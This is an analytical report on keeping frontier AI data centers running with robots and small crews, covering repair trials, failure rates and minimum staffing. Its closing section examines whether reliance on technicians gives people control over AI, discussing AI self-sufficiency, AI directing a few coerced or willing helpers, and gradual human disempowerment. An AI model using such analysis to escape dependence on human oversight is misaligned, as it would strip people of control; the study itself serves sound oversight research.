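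The robot then has to find the part the diagnostic software picked. In *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?*, Xie and Li (2023) tested an inspection robot in a working data center and let staff take control of it through a virtual reality headset. People still had to recheck some equipment and replace parts. Meta's inventory robots can't tell a green indicator light from a red one because their cameras are grayscale.

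Meta has been testing two dual-armed robots from Watney Robotics on network cables in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Machines from ABB reseat components at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Meta is also testing a robotic arm from Kinova that power-cycles servers, though this may save few visits because engineers can usually do that remotely. According to TechRepublic, Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't ready for the dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems.

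Microsoft's researchers started with fiber-optic links. When a link fails, technicians first reseat the transceiver, then clean it and the end of the fiber, then replace the transceiver or cable, and finally replace the network card or switch. Hong and colleagues built one prototype that grips transceivers and another that detaches the fiber from the transceiver, inspects and cleans both, and reconnects them. The operation takes a few minutes. Inspecting eight fibers takes less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. If the machine can't confirm that the parts are clean, it calls for a technician. The team hasn't tried to automate laying new fiber.

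Microsoft's *CRAFT*, a web page about the company's robotics team, describes a later demonstration in which a robot removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 chips. Microsoft says the success rate was high but gives no figure.

| Step | Furthest stage in these projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the rack | Production | Meta's rack movers and inventory robots |
| Find and inspect the equipment | Production for inventory, trial for faults | Meta; Xie and Li's inspection robot |
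| Unplug and reconnect cables | Supervised trial | Watney robots at Meta |
| Release coolant fittings and pull the tray | Design study | Proposed machines for orbital data centers |
| Reseat the part | Supervised trial | ABB machines at Meta |
| Replace the part | Demonstration | Microsoft's transceiver robots |
| Check the connection | Demonstration | Microsoft's fiber inspection |

Other companies have announced robots that were not yet ready for regular use. Alibaba was still developing a disk-swapping robot in 2023, according to Xie and Li. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

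### How often robots succeed

The most detailed success rates come from laboratories. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) built a mock rack panel and trained a robot arm to unplug a fiber connector, wipe it on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. People at the chipmaker Analog Devices gave about 100 training demonstrations of each phase, operating the robot remotely with a separate controller arm. The team then ran 48 trials with each of six combinations of cameras and other sensors.

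The best combination scored 76 percent, averaged across two phases, grasping the connector and inserting it. He and colleagues calculated the score by adding the successful grasps to the successful insertions and dividing by 96. The five best combinations grasped the connector in 88 to 98 percent of trials, so the top one must have completed both phases in only about 54 to 65 percent.

The test was also easier than real work. Every other port on the panel was empty, because the two-fingered gripper couldn't work cleanly on a tightly packed panel. Small changes to the scene made the robot fail, such as removing a red plastic block that had been in the background during training. Cropping the camera images fixed that problem, but He and colleagues think the software still relies on irrelevant details of the scene.

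In a different laboratory task, Azulay, Kondap and colleagues (2025) had a two-armed robot route cables around a test board, with an average success rate of 84 percent.

Even robots that complete most repairs can leave people with a lot of work. On the cautious estimate, technicians at the reference cluster make about 65 repair visits a day. If robots made those visits and succeeded 60 percent of the time, people would have to finish 26 jobs a day. At 99 percent, they would have to finish about two every three days. A complete repair is also harder to do reliably than a single step. If a repair has six steps and each succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 74 percent of repairs succeed.

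To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails in fewer than one operation in 1,000, a robot must complete about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, according to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, an August 2026 paper by Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A large cluster with 65 visits a day could run that many trials in about seven weeks. An operator that used robots regularly would soon know how reliable they were, whether or not it published the results.

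### Why cables, connectors and coolant are hard

Cables bend and move, so a robot can't rely on a stored map of where they are. They also overlap, hiding one another and the part the robot needs to reach. *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments Using 3D Scene Understanding* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds a 3D model of the cables from camera images, then plans how the gripper can push them aside to reach the transceiver. Microsoft has also demonstrated a robot that uses one arm to part the cables with a chopstick-like tool while the other arm plugs in the transceiver.

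A repair can cause a new fault if it disturbs a neighboring cable. Hong and colleagues warn that moving a fiber may make its link lose data briefly, and that vibration can affect nearby hardware. In a training cluster, a robot that repaired one server while interrupting a link to another could stall the whole job. Human technicians cause the same problem, but a robot's software can report in advance which cables it will touch, giving engineers time to move work off those links.

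To plug in a connector, a robot must align it to less than a millimeter, often while the gripper or the connector blocks the camera's view. When the view is blocked, the robot has to use force sensors to guide the connector into the port. In tests by He and colleagues, force readings helped with insertion but not with grasping or cleaning.

The variety of parts makes these tasks harder for robots. Large cloud companies use tens of transceiver designs. Standards fix the shape of the end that plugs in, but the end a person pulls varies in shape, material and stiffness. Some fiber connectors have flat faces, while others have faces angled at eight degrees.

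Coolant fittings are riskier for a robot to connect than network cables. A robot can usually retry a badly seated plug, but a badly seated fitting may leak onto electronics, and the leak may appear only after the pressure returns. Before opening a fitting, the robot or the control system has to shut off the server and isolate its coolant without disrupting the flow to other servers. Turyshev proposes that the fittings in each orbital coolant loop leak no more than 10 micrograms a second in total, or about 0.3 kg a year. A site on Earth could easily replace that much coolant, but even a small leak could ruin a server if it dripped in the wrong place.

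### Fixed machines, mobile arms and redesigned hardware

Fixed machines work best when the equipment never moves. Several companies sell robotic patch panels, which reconnect fibers within a frame, and the German internet exchange operator DE-CIX uses such robots. Each socket has a known position, so the machine mostly needs to move along two axes and plug in a cable.

Adding such a machine to existing equipment can be difficult. IEEE ComSoc's *Automating Fiber Testing in the Last Mile* describes a robot for a telecom cabinet with 288 ports and about four inches of clearance in front of them. Installing it in an unmodified cabinet was harder than its developers expected.

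Fixed machines would also spend most of their time idle. With 65 visits a day across about 1,560 racks, a machine built into each rack would work once every 24 days. If each machine ran on a rail along a row of 20 racks, the cluster would need 78 of them, and each would make less than one visit a day.

Mobile arms and humanoids could each serve many more racks and use the aisles and handles already built for people. The US company Hyperscale Data plans to use humanoids at its data center in Michigan. Its robotics subsidiary was due to start building the first 30 in the third quarter of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* (2026). This was a plan by a company that makes the robots, so it is weak evidence of how well they work.

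Hong and colleagues argue against humanoid robots because the human body is poorly suited to data center work. Racks can hold equipment at heights up to about 2.3 meters, and even skilled technicians struggle to lift heavy parts above their heads. Fingers often don't fit between the cables. They prefer small robots that share common parts and have grippers made for particular jobs. Their argument is strong for routine work, but a site with only specialized robots would still need people for unusual repairs.

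The third option is to redesign the hardware so that a simple machine can swap it out. Hong and colleagues want fewer and simpler component designs, and SoftBank has developed a cable-free rack for robots to service. Turyshev proposes computer cartridges that draw 5 kilowatts and weigh about 25 kg. Each slides into a bay and connects to power, data and cooling at the back, so there are no loose cables to handle.

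A machine would replace a cartridge as follows:

1. Software moves the cartridge's work elsewhere.
2. The system cuts off power and coolant, and sensors confirm that both are off.
3. The machine grips the cartridge, releases it and pulls it out, stopping if it meets too much resistance.
4. The machine inspects the bay and inserts a new cartridge.
5. Automated tests check the electrical, optical and cooling connections before the cartridge takes any work.

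Turyshev allows 1 to 1.5 hours for this, about the same as the 1.5 hours assumed for a technician's visit to the reference cluster. He rates autonomous cartridge machinery for space at about 3 to 4 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, which is the laboratory stage.

An owner on Earth could instead use carts like Meta's to swap out whole racks, which technicians would repair in a workshop during the day. A fault in one server would then take 64 or 72 GPUs out of service, and someone would still have to disconnect the rack's power, network and coolant. Redesigned servers look like the better solution for new sites, but mobile arms are more practical for existing ones, at least until the owner replaces the computers.

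### Who does what in an orbital data center

Turyshev's paper is unusually explicit about which tasks go to robots and which go to people. Nobody has operating data for the design it describes, and the paper's failure rates and repair times are assumptions.

| Work | Who does it first | Who takes over if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and moving computing jobs | Software | Engineers on Earth |
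| Replacing computers, storage and transceivers | Automatic or remotely operated machines | A visiting robot |
| Replacing pumps, valves and batteries | Robots operated remotely by people | A visiting robot or a short-term crew |
| Stuck connectors, unexplained leaks and damaged wiring | Several robots with special tools | Astronauts |
| First-of-a-kind upgrades | Robots supervised from Earth | Visiting or resident technicians |

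Even in a space data center with a permanent crew, robots would do all the routine replacements. The crew would spend its time on faults that don't match known patterns, damaged parts and stuck robots. Turyshev considers autonomous handling of loose cables in space speculative.

The number of hours that people work on site each year, per megawatt of IT power, is:

hours = robot operations × share that need a person × hours for each + hours of planned work

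| Case | Operations | Share needing a person | Hours for each | Planned hours | Total hours per MW | FTE at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 350 | 0.1% | 8 | 20 | 23 | 13 |
| Nominal | 400 | 0.1% | 12 | 30 | 35 | 19 |
| High | 500 | 0.5% | 20 | 40 | 90 | 50 |

A 1 GW site would therefore need 23,000 to 90,000 crew hours a year, nominally about 35,000. At 1,800 hours per person, 35,000 hours is about 19 full-time equivalents. Turyshev estimates 20 to 25 people because he expects each crew member to have only 1,500 to 1,700 hours a year for technical work.

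Planned work accounts for 30 of the nominal 35 hours per megawatt, and the 30 hours are an assumption. The other five hours cover operations that robots fail to complete, assuming they complete 99.9 percent after retries and help from other robots. If one operation in ten needed a person instead, the total would rise to 510 hours per megawatt, or about 283 FTE at 1 GW.

The crew hours also exclude workers on Earth. Based on Turyshev's repair times, replacing pumps, valves and batteries would take about 100 robot-hours per megawatt each year. If each robot needed one remote operator while it did this work, a 1 GW site would need about 56 FTE on Earth, roughly three times the nominal crew. Other people would monitor the site, make the spare parts and launch 5,300 to 9,000 metric tons of supplies a year.

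The nominal orbital crew comes to about 0.02 FTE per MW. Large AI sites on Earth have 0.8 to 1.5 workers per MW, but the figures aren't comparable because they cover different work. The workforce on Earth includes guards, managers, warehouse staff and people who install new racks. In orbit, robots do the installation and there are no guards, but the crew also helps maintain solar panels, radiators and the robots.

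Comparing hardware failures is more useful. Turyshev assumes 24 failed computer cartridges per MW each year. At SAKURAONE's fault rate, about 10 to 37 servers per MW in the reference cluster would need hands-on repair. His assumed rate is therefore plausible, even though a cartridge is smaller than a server and space is a harsher environment. The small crew depends mainly on robots being far more reliable than those in published tests.

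### The people robots need

Robots replace some technicians but also create work, because people must supervise them, repair them and finish the jobs they fail to complete. Hong and colleagues recognize the risk that today's data center technicians could simply become robot technicians.

The cautious estimate for the reference cluster is 35,700 hours of repair work a year, or 20 FTE. If robots did all of it at half the speed of a technician, they would need about 71,400 hours. That would take about 31 robots if each can work 3,500 hours a year and the owner keeps the fleet 65 percent busy so that repairs don't queue.

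The table assumes that people have to finish one visit in ten, spending 1.5 hours on each, and that each robot needs 100 hours of upkeep a year. The upkeep figure is deliberately high. Turyshev's failure rates imply only about 2 to 8 hours a year for major repairs, but a robot also needs cleaning, calibration and new grippers.

| Supervision | Supervisors (FTE) | Finishing failed jobs (FTE) | Robot upkeep (FTE) | Total (FTE) |
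|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person per robot | 40 | 2 | 2 | 43 |
| One person per two robots | 20 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| One person per ten robots | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Totals may differ from the sum of the rounded figures.

With one supervisor per robot, the robots would need more than twice as many people as they replaced. They would save labor only if each person could supervise more than about two and a half of them. Faster robots would reduce the labor needed, but a lower success rate would increase it. If people had to finish 40 percent of visits, the total with one supervisor per ten robots would rise from about 8 to 14 FTE.

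Supervisors can work remotely. Keeping one available at all hours would take 4.9 FTE, but several sites could share that team. Only the people who finish failed jobs and look after the robots, about 4 FTE in this example, would have to work on site.

One Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping robot could eventually remove up to 80 percent of the work in some roles, though this is one person's guess. Meta also says it needs more skilled workers, and it has started programs to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. Its current robot trials involve little of the work those trades do.

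## How few people could keep a frontier cluster running

On cautious assumptions, about 39 people could keep the reference cluster at full service, and about 26 could limit its losses to 10 percent of the servers over a year. Four people living on site might keep it running for 30 days. A campus with 1 GW of IT power, about the size of the largest sites in late 2026, would need roughly 224 people for full service, 144 to limit losses to 10 percent over a year, and 20 to keep running for 30 days. These crews include only technicians. The 120 to 225 people who would normally work at the reference cluster also include guards, managers and installers. All of the crews would depend on people elsewhere for electricity, parts and software support.

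### How fast the cluster shrinks without repairs

On the cautious estimate, 43.5 of the 12,500 servers develop a fault each day that needs hands-on repair. If nobody repairs them, and every remaining server keeps the same chance of failing, the number still working after t days is:

working servers = 12,500 × e^(−0.00348 × t)

The constant 0.00348 is the share of servers that fail each day (43.5 ÷ 12,500). Half of the servers have failed after about 199 days (0.693 ÷ 0.00348). The daily loss shrinks over time because fewer servers are left to fail. The table also shows the decline at the 4 to 15 hands-on repairs a day implied by SAKURAONE's fault rate.

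| Days without repairs | 43.5 failures a day | 15 a day | 4 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% still working | 96% | 99% |
| 100 | 71% | 89% | 97% |
| 200 | 50% | 79% | 94% |
| 365 | 28% | 65% | 89% |

At four failures a day, the cluster would take almost six years to lose half its servers, which is longer than owners usually keep them.

A training job would run into trouble much sooner. In a simulation with hypothetical failure and repair rates, Pattabiraman and colleagues found that a pool of 4,160 servers was enough for a job that needed 4,096. The same proportion would give the reference cluster about 195 spares, which would last four or five days without hands-on repairs. After that, the job would have to shrink. Salpekar and colleagues describe a way to do this by running the job as several replicas, so that a failure stops only the replica it occurs in. In a test with 98,000 GPUs,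 the method cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three. A shrinking cluster could therefore keep training, but more slowly.

### Why the real decline could be slower or faster

The calculation assumes that all servers are equally likely to fail, which probably makes it too pessimistic. At Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was excluded from a job. If 5 percent of the reference cluster's servers caused half of its failures, most of that 5 percent would drop out within two or three months, and the cluster would take about 350 days to lose half its servers. The true effect may be smaller, because Lablup's operators excluded some servers for being slow or as a precaution.

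Many of the losses would also be reversible. If half of the failed servers needed only a reseat, a repair crew that arrived after 199 days could bring the cluster from 50 percent to 75 percent. At 1.5 hours per server, trying a reseat on all 6,250 failed servers would take 50 technicians about five weeks.

Failures in shared equipment could speed up the decline. Rack switches are a minor problem. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites Alibaba data showing that 0.051 percent of them have a critical error or crash each month, which is less than one a month for the reference cluster if each of its 1,560 racks has one switch. The core devices that connect many racks are harder to fix remotely. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that Facebook's repair software fixed 99.7 percent of rack-switch failures but only 75 percent of core-device failures.

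Newer racks could lose capacity even faster, because they link more GPUs together. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) explains that one failed GPU can keep its linked group from working as a unit. Suppose the cluster's 100,000 GPUs were split into about 1,390 racks of 72, with the same 43.5 faults a day. If the software couldn't work around a missing GPU, half of the racks would be unusable after 22 days.

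Counting working servers also overstates useful capacity, because some servers slow down without failing. Lablup cites a study in which 59 percent of large training jobs encountered slow servers, which delayed the average job by about 35 percent. Without engineers to find them, a few slow servers could delay the whole run.

The failure rate also changes with age, and is often high when hardware is new and again when it wears out. GreenNode, a cloud provider, found that 9 of its 128 new H100 servers failed in initial testing. A cluster left unattended in its first month could therefore shrink faster than the table shows, while one left unattended in its second year might shrink more slowly. In an old cluster, losses would speed up again as fans, drives and power supplies wore out.

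### Power or cooling could fail first

The decline described above applies only while the building keeps working. A cooling failure with no working backup, or a breaker that opened and stayed open, would stop thousands of servers at once. Data Center Knowledge's *What Is an Unmanned Data Center, and Should You Use One?* points out that architects of ordinary sites may put little emphasis on automatic recovery because they assume someone will be there to fix things.

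Outages at staffed sites give a rough starting point for estimating the time to such a fault. According to ITPro's *Data center staff are getting burnt out*, Uptime found that about half of operators had an outage in the past three years. If that applied to individual sites and outages came at a steady rate, a site would have a 2 percent chance of an outage in 30 days and a 12 percent chance in 200 days. The risk of losing a whole staffed site is lower, because many operators have several sites and many outages affect only part of one. Equinix's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026) also notes that outages have become less frequent for five years in a row.

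An unstaffed site would fail more often, but how much more often is unknown. If outages were ten times as frequent, which is a guess, about 17 percent of such sites would stop within 30 days and half within about 110 days, well before ordinary faults disabled half their servers. A site with dry coolers, automatic restarts and a reliable grid could run much longer, while one whose chillers need a manual reset after every voltage dip could stop in the first week.

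Some faults would stop only one hall. If the reference cluster had ten halls with separate cooling, permanently losing one would use up the entire 10 percent allowance. The estimate for that goal therefore includes people who can respond to power and cooling faults at any hour.

### The assumptions behind the crew estimates

Like Uptime Institute's staffing standard, the estimates use two limits: the yearly hours of repair and maintenance, and the posts that must be filled at all hours. The smallest crew is whichever limit needs more people, because those on duty can do repairs and maintenance between alarms. The estimates also make these assumptions:

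- The reference cluster fills two buildings. The 1 GW campus has ten buildings and 500,000 newer GPUs that draw 2 kilowatts each, so it has five times as many server repairs but 6.7 times as much power and cooling equipment to maintain.
- Each server repair takes 2.25 hours in total, as in the earlier estimate.
- Normal maintenance of power and cooling takes 225 hours a year per MW of IT power, about the same as in the earlier breakdown for Fairwater. The crew does half of it under the 10 percent goal and a quarter of it in the 30-day case, putting off jobs such as battery tests and breaker cleaning.
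- Full service takes two people on duty in every building at all hours. The other goals take two people for every two buildings.
- Everyone can do both server and facilities work.
- In the 30-day case, the crew lives on site, works 12 hours every day and repairs no servers.

The assumption that one pair can cover two buildings has some precedent. In Data Center Knowledge's *Rules Rewritten*, an operator describes plans during the pandemic to limit extended monitoring shifts on some campuses to the central building. Living on site also has precedent, since some operators housed staff there or in nearby hotels early in the pandemic (Uptime Institute, 2020).

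### The smallest crews

The last column replaces the cautious repair rate with SAKURAONE's lowest rate, which is four hands-on repairs a day for the reference cluster and 20 for the campus.

| Site and goal | Repair hours | Maintenance hours | Crew for the work | Always on duty | Crew for the posts | Smallest crew | With few repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference cluster, full service | 35,700 | 33,750 | 39 | 4 | 19 | 39 | 21 |
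| Reference cluster, 10% loss | 29,500 | 16,900 | 26 | 2 | 10 | 26 | 10 |
| Reference cluster, 30 days | 0 | 690 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 GW campus, full service | 178,600 | 225,000 | 224 | 20 | 97 | 224 | 134 |
| 1 GW campus, 10% loss | 147,400 | 112,500 | 144 | 10 | 49 | 144 | 63 |
| 1 GW campus, 30 days | 0 | 4,600 | 13 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Accepting a 10 percent loss of servers reduces the year's repairs to 13,100, only 17 percent fewer than at full service. The crew can ignore every broken server for the first 30 days, but then it has to repair 39 a day to keep 11,250 running. Most of the saving in staff comes from putting off maintenance, which can't go on forever. At four failures a day, however, the cluster wouldn't reach the 10 percent limit until day 329.

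The 30-day goal requires only enough people to fill the posts. With 12-hour shifts, two people can fill each post, instead of the usual 4.9. The reference cluster would lose about 10 percent of its servers in the month on the cautious estimate, or 1 percent at the lowest failure rate. Four people could fill two posts but would leave no margin for illness, so a sensible owner would want at least five. Working 84 hours a week would also tire people quickly, and they would make more mistakes with nobody else there to catch them.

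Two people may be too few in an emergency. *Mission Critical* argues that a well-trained pair can resolve most cooling, generator and fire-protection incidents before computers go down. But Microsoft's crew of three in Sydney couldn't restart the chillers in time. The small crews in the table therefore need equipment that recovers from most faults by itself.

Over several years, every crew would have to grow to do the postponed maintenance and replace obsolete servers.

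### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time for the reference cluster at full service, where the starting crew is 39.

| Input | Starting value | Changed to | Smallest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | 87 | 29 | 25 |
| | | 219 | 69 |
| Share needing hands | 50% | 14% | 24 |
| | | 77% | 49 |
| Robots | None | One remote supervisor per ten robots | 26, of whom 22 on site |
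| | | One supervisor per robot | 62 |
| Skill | 1.5 hours per visit | 3 hours, for novices | 58 |
| Power and cooling maintenance | 33,750 hours | Half | 29 |
| | | Double | 57 |

The failure rates come from two Meta research clusters with older A100 chips. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.34 failures per 1,000 servers a day at one and 6.50 at the other, equivalent to 29 and 81 a day for the reference cluster. At the second, the monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5, and the 219 in the table is based on the high figure. Several of the peaks had causes that technicians alone couldn't fix, such as a driver bug. Others came from a few servers with bad network links, or from a new health check that revealed faults nobody had noticed.

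The failure rate has the widest range in the table only because of that temporary peak. Among the inputs with measured long-run values, the share of failures that need hands-on repair has the largest effect, raising the crew size from 24 at its low value to 49 at its high value. This share is poorly known because the low value comes from only 21 faults and the high value is an upper limit. An operator could measure it within weeks by recording which failures a reset or reboot fixes.

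Halving or doubling maintenance hours has a similar effect, though that range is arbitrary. Maintenance hours matter even more on the 1 GW campus, where they make up more than half of the work. Pumps, breakers and chillers that need less attention would therefore reduce a large campus's crew more than better servers would.

Robots could bring the crew down to 26 at best, because they would leave the power and cooling work to people.

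Novices are a more realistic substitute for skilled server technicians, because software such as Google's already makes many of the decisions. Nscale, an AI cloud company, says its system tells the technician the hall, rack, slot and exact task. If novices took twice as long per visit, the repair crew would grow from 20 to 40, but the owner could train them quickly. A few experts would still have to handle machines that kept failing. If 6 percent of the 43.5 daily repairs each needed four hours of an expert's time, that would take about two people.

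Mistakes could still be expensive. Wen and colleagues warn that inappropriate repairs can damage hardware, for example when someone swaps a high-voltage part with the power on. Novices also can't legally work on live electrical equipment in the US. An owner could therefore use novices for most server repairs, but would still need qualified electricians and cooling technicians.

### The people outside the fence

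The on-site crew can't run the cluster alone. Lablup's 63 servers depended on five organizations, including the GPU maker's Korean branch and the storage supplier. The five shared monitoring data and together found a storage bottleneck that had not appeared in tests on two to four servers.

Manufacturers' specialists are also hard to replace, as the servicing delays in *SIGMA* show. GreenNode had to arrange its returns with both the server maker and Nvidia. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* assumes that recovering from a hardware failure takes three to five days, but notes that it may take longer when the parts are in high demand.

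The table gives a hypothetical minimum for the outside workers who would directly support the reference cluster for a year. It assumes a nearby gas plant supplies the power. All the staffing levels are assumptions.

| Group | People needed | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Remote engineers | 3 at all hours | 15 |
| Power plant | 4 at all hours, 10 on weekdays | 31 |
| Gas pipeline | 2 at all hours, 5 on weekdays | 16 |
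| Grid control and repair | 2 at all hours, 6 on weekdays | 17 |
| Water supply | 1 at all hours | 5 |
| Manufacturers' specialists | 10 on weekdays | 12 |
| Parts storage and delivery | 5 on weekdays | 6 |
| Total | | About 100 |

Even this low estimate is more than twice the full-service crew. In reality, each group belongs to a larger organization that serves many customers. A grid control room needs roughly the same number of people whether it supplies one data center or a million homes, so any share of its staff assigned to one cluster is somewhat arbitrary. The total also leaves out the people who extract the gas, make the parts, and supply food, fuel and transport to everyone else.

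### How long stored fuel, water and parts would last

If the grid failed and no fuel trucks arrived, electricity would run out first. The tanks would hold about 610,000 gallons of diesel if they stored enough for 48 hours at the site's average load, which is a generous assumption for a site this large. Running at that load for 30 days would take 9.1 million gallons.

The crew could make the fuel last longer by shutting down most of the cluster. Spread over 30 days, 610,000 gallons would supply about 12 MW, or 7 percent of the normal load, which is enough for roughly 750 servers and their cooling. Without the grid, the crew could therefore keep a small part of the site running for 30 days and protect the rest, but it couldn't continue a frontier training run. A site with its own gas turbines could run at full power for as long as the pipeline supplied gas, but few sites could store much gas.

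Water could run out just as quickly at a site that uses evaporation to remove heat. Removing 150 MW of heat this way evaporates about 5,300 metric tons of water a day, too much to store a month's supply. Sites with dry coolers avoid this problem because their water stays in closed loops.

Spare parts would last longer. RDP, an Indian hardware seller, recommends keeping spares for a few percent of the installed transceivers and cables. If the cluster had 100,000 network links and spares for 3 percent of them, the stock would last 55 days at the five-year average link life that *MCCL* (2026) cites, or more than four years at Alibaba's measured failure rate.

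The stock of server parts is harder to estimate. Suppose the site has enough parts to fix 250 servers, or 2 percent of the cluster. If a third of the 43.5 daily repairs need a new part, the stock lasts about 17 days. If only four repairs a day need one, it lasts about two months.

Technicians could then take parts from broken servers. If each one supplied enough to repair four others, the cluster would lose about three servers a day for lack of parts instead of 14.5, and would take more than a year to lose 10 percent. This would work poorly if the same part failed in every server. GPU memory is the most common cause of interruptions at Meta, so technicians might run short of working GPUs while they still had plenty of good fans and processors.

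If everyone outside the cluster disappeared, the supply of parts would hardly matter because the power would soon fail. Popular Science's *Without humans, what would happen to Earth?* quotes an expert who expects electricity and water to stop flowing quickly. Quartz estimates that nuclear plants would suffer failures like Fukushima's within one to two weeks of the last operator leaving. After the grid failed, the reference cluster might run on diesel for two days, however many robots or technicians it had.

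### Other estimates of the smallest crew

Published estimates for single sites are similar to or lower than those above. An older article in Data Center Dynamics says 30 people or fewer run a "huge webscale facility." That is close to the 21 to 39 estimated for the reference cluster, though the article describes simpler servers and gives no power figure. In 2021, Ascierto reported that managers expected automation to leave "just one or a handful of technicians on-site." Even that would imply a staff of about five to 15 if the site had to be covered at all hours.

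Turyshev puts the staff for a 1 GW orbital data center at 20 to 25 people. That is far fewer than the 134 to 224 estimated here for full service on Earth, mainly because he assumes very reliable robots.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine a cluster the size of the reference cluster with nobody on site. They find power and cooling manageable but consider the network's need for constant hands-on upkeep a severe obstacle. Their alternative is to install many spare servers and links, which they think only a well-funded state would accept, and only to keep the site secret. They don't estimate staff numbers, but their reasoning fits the decline calculation. At 43.5 failures a day, an owner who wanted 12,500 working servers after a year without repairs would have to start with about 44,500.

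The largest disagreement is about the whole supply chain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, debate how many people it would take to sustain a population of AI systems and the mines, factories and power plants that supply them. Cotra suggests it might take only a thousand, or thousands, alongside millions of robots. These people could be unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces, with AI telling them what to do. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people.

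Lee's main argument is that the work is spread around the world, so even if robots do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone has to be there for the rest. The staffing arithmetic supports him, since a thousand people can keep one person on duty at all hours at only about 205 sites, and the supply chain for chips and electricity has far more sites than that. Cotra's number could still be enough if robots needed help so rarely that people could travel between sites, or if AI systems redesigned the supply chain to use fewer sites.

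Lee and Cotra also disagree about how hard it would be to replace semiconductor workers' knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know isn't written down. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and capable systems to work out the rest by trial and error. This disagreement matters for a single cluster only once its stored parts and usable scrap run out, which could take months or years.

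## Whether dependence on technicians gives people control over AI

Technicians probably give people only weak control over AI. A cluster can't run for years without them, but they seldom know what its computers are doing, and an owner could keep it going for weeks with a handful of staff. The argument that they do provide control has four premises:

1. AI systems can't keep running without these workers.
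2. The workers would find out if something were seriously wrong.
3. Enough of them could and would refuse to work at the same time.
4. Nobody could replace them before the refusal took effect.

If any of these is false, the cluster keeps running.

### Why being needed gives people influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a much broader version of this argument. They think economies and governments serve human interests partly because they can't function without human labor. A state that needs skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and give them rights. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people, who can refuse orders. States that live mainly on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

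If AI does most of the work, strikes lose their force, and a government that taxes AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and states would each hand work to AI to keep up with their competitors. Kulveit and colleagues believe people's loss of influence could become irreversible, and they know of no plausible plan to prevent it.

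The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress while people gradually lose influence. For data centers, the assumption of uninterrupted progress is most doubtful in robotics, which has advanced more slowly than software.

### How long AI will need people

In their 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could do without people. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as systems that could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. Such systems would have to run mines, chip factories and power plants as well as data centers. She thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

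Much of the dispute is about what limits robots. Cotra thinks it is mostly software. Companies already build humanoid robots by the thousands, so better AI could make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also a problem, especially the hands, and he doubts that robots will soon be cheap, durable and easy to repair. His example is a company whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed to work well six years ago but still aren't everywhere. Cotra also thinks a very capable AI might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny, partly biological machines, which Lee considers less likely to arrive soon.

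For control, AI directing the people it still needs for physical work is a more important milestone than robots replacing them. Lee thinks it could become possible a decade or more earlier, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. As in their estimates for the whole supply chain, Cotra thinks thousands of people might be enough, while Lee suggests tens of millions but isn't sure of the figure.

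Cotra guesses that AI systems need tens of millions of people today, and Lee agrees. She wants researchers to track how that number shrinks. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing helpers could keep the AI running. Lee replies that if AI needed only a thousand people for physical work, it could make do with robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them. If he is right, AI would depend on a tiny human workforce only briefly.

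About 39 technicians could keep the reference cluster at full service, so a single cluster is already far below Cotra's danger level. The cluster's owner would need to persuade only dozens of people to stay, as long as the rest of the supply chain kept working.

### Cotra's thresholds, applied to a cluster

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides automation into three stages. She applies them separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else that AI runs on. The table adapts the stages to a cluster that people have already built.

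| Threshold | Meaning for a whole sector | Meaning for an existing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines can produce something without people, however slowly | Machines can keep some of the cluster running indefinitely, using parts from outside |
| Parity | Removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people | Losing the AI systems would cost more computing than losing the site's staff |
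| Supremacy | Removing the people would increase output | The cluster would run better with nobody on site |

Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because tractors would stand idle without people. In chess, a human partner only makes the computer play worse, so computers have reached supremacy. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She expects production to follow once AI systems have learned the physical skills and have enough machines.

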